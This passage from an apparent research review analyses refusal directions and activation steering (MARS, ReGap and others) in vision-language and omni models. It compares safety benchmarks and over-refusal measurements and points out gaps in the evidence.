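MARS produced its largest gain, 59.4 points, in Qwen3-VL, where refusal rose in all 13 categories of harm. The paper's breakdown by category gives Molmo2 an overall rate of 67.8% instead of 69.2%, which makes little difference.

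With MARS, InternVL still answered 88.1% of the requests, although the same method had raised its refusal rate on HADES to 88.3%. Coloured still images may be a poor reference for video, which could have kept the gate closed for most requests. Or the gate may have opened, but the step was too weak to cause refusal. The share of videos on which MARS steered the model would help distinguish these explanations.

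The researchers did not run the steered models on harmless videos, so it is unclear whether the extra refusals were selective. A high refusal rate on unsafe inputs can be misleading without that comparison. Uncentred steering made Molmo2 refuse 97.1% of unsafe ViSU images, but also 99.2% of safe ones.

One published Qwen3-VL example also shows how phrase matching can exaggerate a change in the model's behaviour. The user asks how to organise public opposition to a candidate, based on a sign in the video. The unsteered model gives advice on a lawful demonstration. With MARS, the model first declines to help with illegal or harmful activities, then gives similar advice on a peaceful protest. Phrase matching counts the second response as a refusal because it contains "I can't".

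### What transfers from text

MARS uses the text-derived direction both to detect unsafe inputs and to make the model refuse them, and it steers only the inputs it detects as unsafe. With MARS, Qwen3-VL refused an additional 64.3% of the unsafe ViSU images, so MARS must have detected at least that share as unsafe. This bears on whether models miss the harm in images, because it means that the model's activations for most of these images had something in common with its activations for harmful text, even when the unsteered model captioned the images without objection.

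That signal may represent harmfulness more than refusal, because the extraction mixes the two. Zhao and colleagues found that adding a harmfulness direction also makes text models refuse, so a harmfulness signal shared between text and images could explain both the detection and the refusals.

The low refusal rates for captioning without steering are not clear safety failures, because a model could reasonably describe a violent picture while refusing to help someone commit violence. The HADES and video results are more relevant, since those requests ask for help with the harmful content.

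Adding the direction only tests whether it is sufficient to cause refusal. Testing whether it is necessary would require ablating it on harmful image requests that the models normally refuse. Qwen3-VL refused 62.0% of the HADES requests without steering, so suitable examples exist. If the models still refused these requests after ablation, their refusals would depend on something besides the text-derived direction.

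The sufficiency test also lacks a control with a different direction. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), which studies refusals of questions that a picture cannot answer, compares its steering with random directions and with directions computed from shuffled labels. An equivalent control for MARS would keep the same gate and step length but steer along a random or shuffled-label direction. Because the selectivity of MARS comes largely from the gate, this control would show whether the steering has to follow the refusal direction.

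Models with weaker safety training seem to have a usable refusal direction too. LLaVA-1.5-13B refused only 33 of the 100 MaliciousInstruct prompts, so D'Incà and colleagues computed its refusal average from those 33. MARS still raised the model's near-zero refusal rates by 32.1 points on HADES and 28.1 points on unsafe ViSU images.

### Which way images move the projection

These results seem to contradict the explanation of safety failures in LLaVA. Zou and colleagues found that images, even blank ones, move harmful requests away from refusal in LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. In the newer models, D'Incà and colleagues found that image activations point towards refusal even when the picture is safe.

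Much of the conflict could come from different reference points. Zou and colleagues compared each image request with a captioned version and measured the change. *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models* (2025) also compares two versions of an input, and projects the difference onto the refusal direction. D'Incà and colleagues measured the angle between the image activation and the refusal direction, without a matching text input for comparison.

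Both findings can hold for the same activations. In the earlier two-dimensional example, harmful text had an average projection of 4.8 and harmless text one of −0.2, with a midpoint of 2.3. Suppose the average fell to 2.1 for the corresponding harmful image requests and rose to 1.3 for the harmless ones. Both image averages would be below the midpoint, so a classifier trained on text would tend to label image requests of both kinds safe, as Zou and colleagues observed. Both averages would also be above zero, so uncentred steering would push the requests towards refusal, as D'Incà and colleagues observed.

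The wording of the requests matters for the same reason. Liu and colleagues began with text that states the harm, so its projection was already high and an image could lower it. A request for a caption is harmless, so its projection probably starts low and has more room to rise. But when Wei and colleagues added images to harmless requests in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the projections barely changed along their direction, which was computed from harmful requests the model refused and harmful requests it answered. An image therefore does not pull every kind of request towards the same middle value in that model, at least along that kind of direction.

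The models may also differ. Zhang and colleagues found that a blank image raised the rate of harmful answers from 48% to 81% in Pixtral-12B and by 39 points in LLaVA-1.5-7B. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the image instead made the model refuse many more sensitive but harmless requests, while refusal of plainly neutral requests rose by only 3 points. This would fit a shift towards refusal large enough to affect borderline requests but not ordinary ones. The change seems recent in the Qwen family, since the same image raised refusal of borderline requests by 8 points in the oldest of three generations, 1 point in the next and 28 points in the newest.

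However, a high projection does not by itself make a model refuse. Safe images aligned most strongly with the refusal direction in Gemma 3 4B, yet without steering the model refused only 0.1% of them. Zhang and colleagues found that a blank image raised Gemma 3 12B's refusal of borderline requests by only 7 to 9 points. If the projection onto a text direction controls refusal in these models, the threshold for images must be higher than zero, and perhaps higher than the threshold for text.

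The choice of layer could also explain some of the disagreement. Zou and colleagues illustrated the shift at layer 15 of LLaVA, while D'Incà and colleagues examined Gemma 3 at the layer where steering best separated safe from unsafe images. *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (2026) reports that the refusal signal weakens in the middle layers of models that accept several kinds of media, so measurements at different depths may differ.

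Researchers could separate these causes by projecting the same harmful and harmless text requests onto the refusal direction, with and without a coloured image, at every layer of LLaVA and Qwen3-VL. If the image lowered the projection for harmful text and raised it for harmless text in both models, the difference in starting points would explain most of the conflict. If the image raised the projection for a request in one model and lowered it for the same request in the other at comparable layers, the models themselves would differ.

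## Refusal directions built from image, audio and unanswerable inputs

MARS takes its refusal direction from text, so its results don't show whether models use a different direction when they refuse image or audio inputs. Researchers can check this by extracting directions from those inputs and comparing them with the text direction.

### A direction for each type of input

Guo and colleagues made this comparison in the three models whose modality shift they had corrected: Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, MiniCPM-o-4.5 and Qwen3-Omni-30B. They used Omni-SafetyBench, which presents 972 harmful requests in 24 formats, including images, speech, video and combinations of these. For each format, they computed a refusal direction as the difference in mean activations at the last token between the requests the model refused and those it answered. They then calculated the cosine similarity between each pair of directions.

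In each of the three models, the directions were highly similar, especially at the final layer. Unrelated vectors with thousands of dimensions would be nearly perpendicular, so Guo and colleagues conclude that different types of input largely share one refusal direction.

The choice of layers could account for some of the similarity. The comparison covered the last 12 layers of the two 36-layer models. Seven of these fall in the last fifth of the model, which Arditi and colleagues had left out of their search. If a model begins most of its refusals with "I'm sorry", its activations in the last layers will look alike whatever led to the refusal.

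The formats also share the same underlying requests. If a model tends to refuse requests about weapons and answer those about gambling in every format, each direction will include that difference in topic. Using different requests for each format and comparing middle layers would address both problems. A causal test would be to ablate the image direction while the model processes harmful text, and the text direction while it processes harmful images.

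A refusal direction shared across formats can still separate refused from answered requests less well in some of them. Cosine similarity doesn't capture this because it ignores the size of the gap between the two groups. Suppose refused and answered text requests have average projections of 4.0 and 1.0 onto the direction, while the averages for image requests are 2.6 and 2.0. If the difference between refused and answered requests points the same way in both formats, the cosine similarity is 1, but the gap for images is only a fifth as large.

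### Drift away from text

To measure this loss of separation, Guo and colleagues projected each input onto the text refusal direction and onto a drift direction, which is the average modality shift with its refusal component removed. In the middle layers of MiniCPM-o-4.5, adding audio moved inputs away from text, and image-only inputs lay furthest away. Inputs of the same type had a similar range of drift whether or not the model refused them.

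The researchers then took harmful requests with similar amounts of drift and calculated how well their refusal projections separated the refused ones from the answered ones. They used the silhouette coefficient. For each request, a is the average distance to the other requests in its own group, and b is the average distance to those in the other group:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The average of s is near 1 for well-separated groups and near or below 0 for overlapping ones. If two refused requests have projections of 4 and 5, and two answered ones have projections of 1 and 2, the average is 0.66. If the refused requests have projections of 2 and 4, and the answered ones 1 and 3, the average is −0.25.

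In all three models, separation fell and compliance rose as drift increased. Before any correction, the models complied with more than 80% of the image requests and 20.8% to 57.6% of the audio requests. These rates cover only responses that a judge model rated as showing an understanding of the request.

The trend does not show that drift causes the loss of separation. Requests with high drift are mostly images, so weaker safety training on images could produce the same pattern. Comparing image requests with different amounts of drift would be a stricter test. The earlier experiment is better causal evidence, because subtracting the drift reduced compliance.

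In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference in Qwen3-VL-32B, where harmful text produced a stronger refusal signal in the late layers than harmful images did.

A refusal direction shared across input types also doesn't guarantee that safety training on one type will carry over to another. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni-3B on image-and-text safety examples from VLGuard, compliance fell from 82.1% to 34.1% on images but rose from 65.6% to 72.8% on video.

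### Correcting drift input by input

Subtracting too much drift damages ordinary performance, so Guo and colleagues developed ReGap, which adjusts the correction for each input. ReGap first runs the input normally and records the input's projection onto the refusal direction at one layer. It then runs the input again with a small correction and measures how much the projection rises. If the rise exceeds a threshold, ReGap applies a strong correction; otherwise, it applies a weak one. This relies on the earlier experiment, in which the projection rose mainly for harmful inputs.

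The researchers compared ReGap against adding the text refusal direction to every input. The table gives average compliance on Omni-SafetyBench and accuracy on OmniBench, a set of harmless questions that require both an image and a recording.

| Model | Compliance, no correction | Compliance, ReGap | Compliance, direction added | Accuracy, no correction | Accuracy, ReGap | Accuracy, direction added |
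|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 65.7% | 20.8% | 3.3% | 32.4% | 34.8% | 15.0% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 64.1% | 27.8% | 19.0% | 47.8% | 49.2% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 54.5% | 27.5% | 25.5% | 48.8% | 49.6% | 35.6% |

Adding the text direction reduced compliance the most, so it can make these models refuse requests in other formats. But the models also lost between about a quarter and a half of their accuracy. Guo and colleagues attribute the loss to false refusals, though wrong or broken answers would also lower accuracy. They steered every input, whereas MARS re-centres the activations and steers only those on the harmful side.

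ReGap kept accuracy at about its original level, but its safety gains varied. On MM-SafetyBench, it lowered compliance from 76.8% to 14.2% in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, but only from 69.8% to 65.4% in MiniCPM-o-4.5. Guo and colleagues set the threshold and correction strengths on Omni-SafetyBench, so these settings may not transfer well to other requests.

Some of the published figures also conflict. For MiniCPM-o-4.5 with audio and text, the strong correction has a listed strength of zero, and ReGap assigned 99% of harmful inputs to it in a separate check. The model always picks the most probable token, so its answers to harmful inputs should hardly change, yet reported compliance falls from 35.2% to 16.6%. With the text direction added, each model's reported accuracy on the audio benchmark MMAU is also identical to its OmniBench accuracy, probably because of a copying error.

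### Directions from mixed sources

A direction could also depend on which examples are used to extract it. A CVPR 2026 paper tested this in a LLaVA model built on Llama 2. The paper's defence uses a refusal direction taken from text to find image tokens that pull a request away from refusal, then reduces the weight of those tokens.

The developers computed the direction from four mixtures of harmful and harmless text prompts, drawn from up to eight data sets. With the defence in place, between 15.9% and 21.2% of HADES attacks succeeded, depending on the mixture. The difference, about 40 of the 750 requests, is probably more than chance, though the developers consider the range narrow. The simplest mixture, of one harmful and one harmless data set, worked best.

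They also computed a direction from 32 HADES examples about harm to animals and used it against all five categories of harm. The success rate averaged 16.0%, compared with 15.9% for a direction computed from every category. The largest difference was in self-harm, where the rate was 12.0% with the animal direction and 8.7% with the other. In text models, however, Joad and colleagues found that ablating a direction from one category of refusal often worked poorly on other categories. The results are hard to compare because the HADES categories all concern harm, and the defence uses the direction only to adjust image tokens.

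These tests show that the defence still works when its reference data changes. The directions themselves may differ, since different vectors could lead the defence to reduce the weight of the same tokens.

### Refusing questions by subject

Some refusals are unrelated to harm. In *Steering to Say No*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) steered four vision-language models, including two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, to answer exam questions in one permitted subject, such as biology, and refuse questions in others.

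The usual extraction method requires examples of refusal, but these models rarely refused such questions even when told to. The researchers therefore ran each forbidden question once by itself and once followed by the start of a refusal, such as "Sorry,". They subtracted the mean activation without this added text from the mean activation with it. The resulting vector may include features of the text as well as the decision to refuse.

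A small trained network then computes how to change the activations for each new question. By human evaluation, the steered models refused 79.5% to 99.5% of forbidden questions and at most 10.5% of permitted ones. One term in the training loss keeps the average changes for permitted and forbidden questions perpendicular. Without this term, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused at least 80.5% of permitted questions in every subject. The steering is therefore selective because of what the network learned, not because of the refusal vector alone.

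Yang and colleagues argue that steering the later text tokens can drown out the image, so that vision contributes only weakly to refusal. To counter this, they added another term to the training loss:

L_vision = 1 − cos(Σr′, Σr)

Here r is the change in activation from a permitted image to a forbidden image followed by a refusal, with no question text, and r′ is the network's corresponding change when the question is present. The loss is 0 if the summed changes point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular, so training pushes the steering towards the change that images alone produce.

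The vision term had a small effect on the activations. The researchers compared LLaVA-1.5-7B's steered activation for an image and question with a reference activation for the image alone. Across six subjects, the cosine similarity ranged from −0.021 to 0.203 without the vision term and from 0.019 to 0.252 with it. The low values fit the claim that vision contributes weakly, but they do not measure how much the image affects whether the model refuses.

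In another test, the researchers left the question text blank, and the model's tendency to begin with a refusal was stronger with the vision term than without it. This suggests the term makes refusal depend more on the image, provided the tendency stays low for permitted images.

The task may also explain why vision contributes little. The wording of an exam question often reveals its subject, so a model can sort many questions without using the picture. Pairing the same neutral question with permitted and forbidden images would better test whether the picture can determine refusal.

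### Questions an image cannot answer

A model may also refuse because a picture lacks the information needed to answer a question. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* reports a direction for this kind of refusal in InternVL3-2B, InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The questions come from MoHoBench. Some have false premises or vague descriptions, some are subjective, and some need context from outside the picture.

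The researchers sorted these questions by whether the model refused or answered them, with the same mix of question types in both groups. They took the difference in mean activations between the groups at the last input token as the direction. All the questions were unanswerable and harmless, so the direction should reflect little difference in harm. It could still reflect how obviously the information was missing.

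They steered a model by adding the direction at one layer, to the last input token and every generated token. They compared it with a random direction of the same length and with a direction computed after shuffling the refused and answered labels within each type of question. The shuffled direction is the more realistic control because it comes from the model's own activations but is no longer linked to refusal.

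The table shows refusal rates on 900 new questions with no added instructions, and then the change in percentage points under each direction. The changes for the two controls are derived from the reported differences between directions.

| Model | Refused, no steering | Refusal direction | Random direction | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9% | +8.0 | −0.1 | −1.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6% | +4.4 | −2.0 | −0.5 |
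| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7% | +5.2 | −0.8 | 0.0 |

The refusal direction also raised refusal when the researchers varied the instructions and their position in the prompt. Across all 21 combinations of model and prompt, refusal rose by 1.1 to 15.1 points, and the increase was statistically significant in 20. The controls make it unlikely that an arbitrary disturbance of this size would have the same effect, though the researchers tried only one random and one shuffled direction per model.

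The effect is much smaller than that of a written instruction to refuse when the image lacks enough evidence, which raised refusal by 19.4 to 45.2 points. The direction can influence these refusals, but at the strength used it controls them much less than refusal directions control responses to harmful requests in many chat models. Ablating it on questions the models normally refuse would show whether those refusals depend on it.

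Steering caused no refusals on 704 image-description requests per model and changed MMMU accuracy by less than half a point. Describing an image is an easy case, though, and questions whose answers depend on a small or unclear detail in the image would be a harder test for over-refusal.

A judge model classified the stated reason for each new refusal that steering produced. Between 42.6% and 81.6% of the new refusals cited insufficient evidence. New refusals that cited safety occurred on at most 1.1% of all questions. This suggests that the direction does not generally make the models treat questions as dangerous.

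The stated reason is weak evidence about the underlying mechanism, though, because nothing in these questions calls for a safety refusal. Even when prompted to refuse unsafe requests, the models cited safety in at most 2.4% of their responses. In text models, Joad and colleagues found that different refusal directions could produce similar refusal rates with different wording. Adding a direction taken from harmful requests might therefore also make a model refuse unanswerable questions and cite missing evidence. It would be more direct to measure the cosine similarity between the harmful-request and unanswerable-question directions, and to steer each kind of request with the direction from the other.

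A brief search found no published test of a refusal direction in a model that both accepts images and reasons at length before answering.
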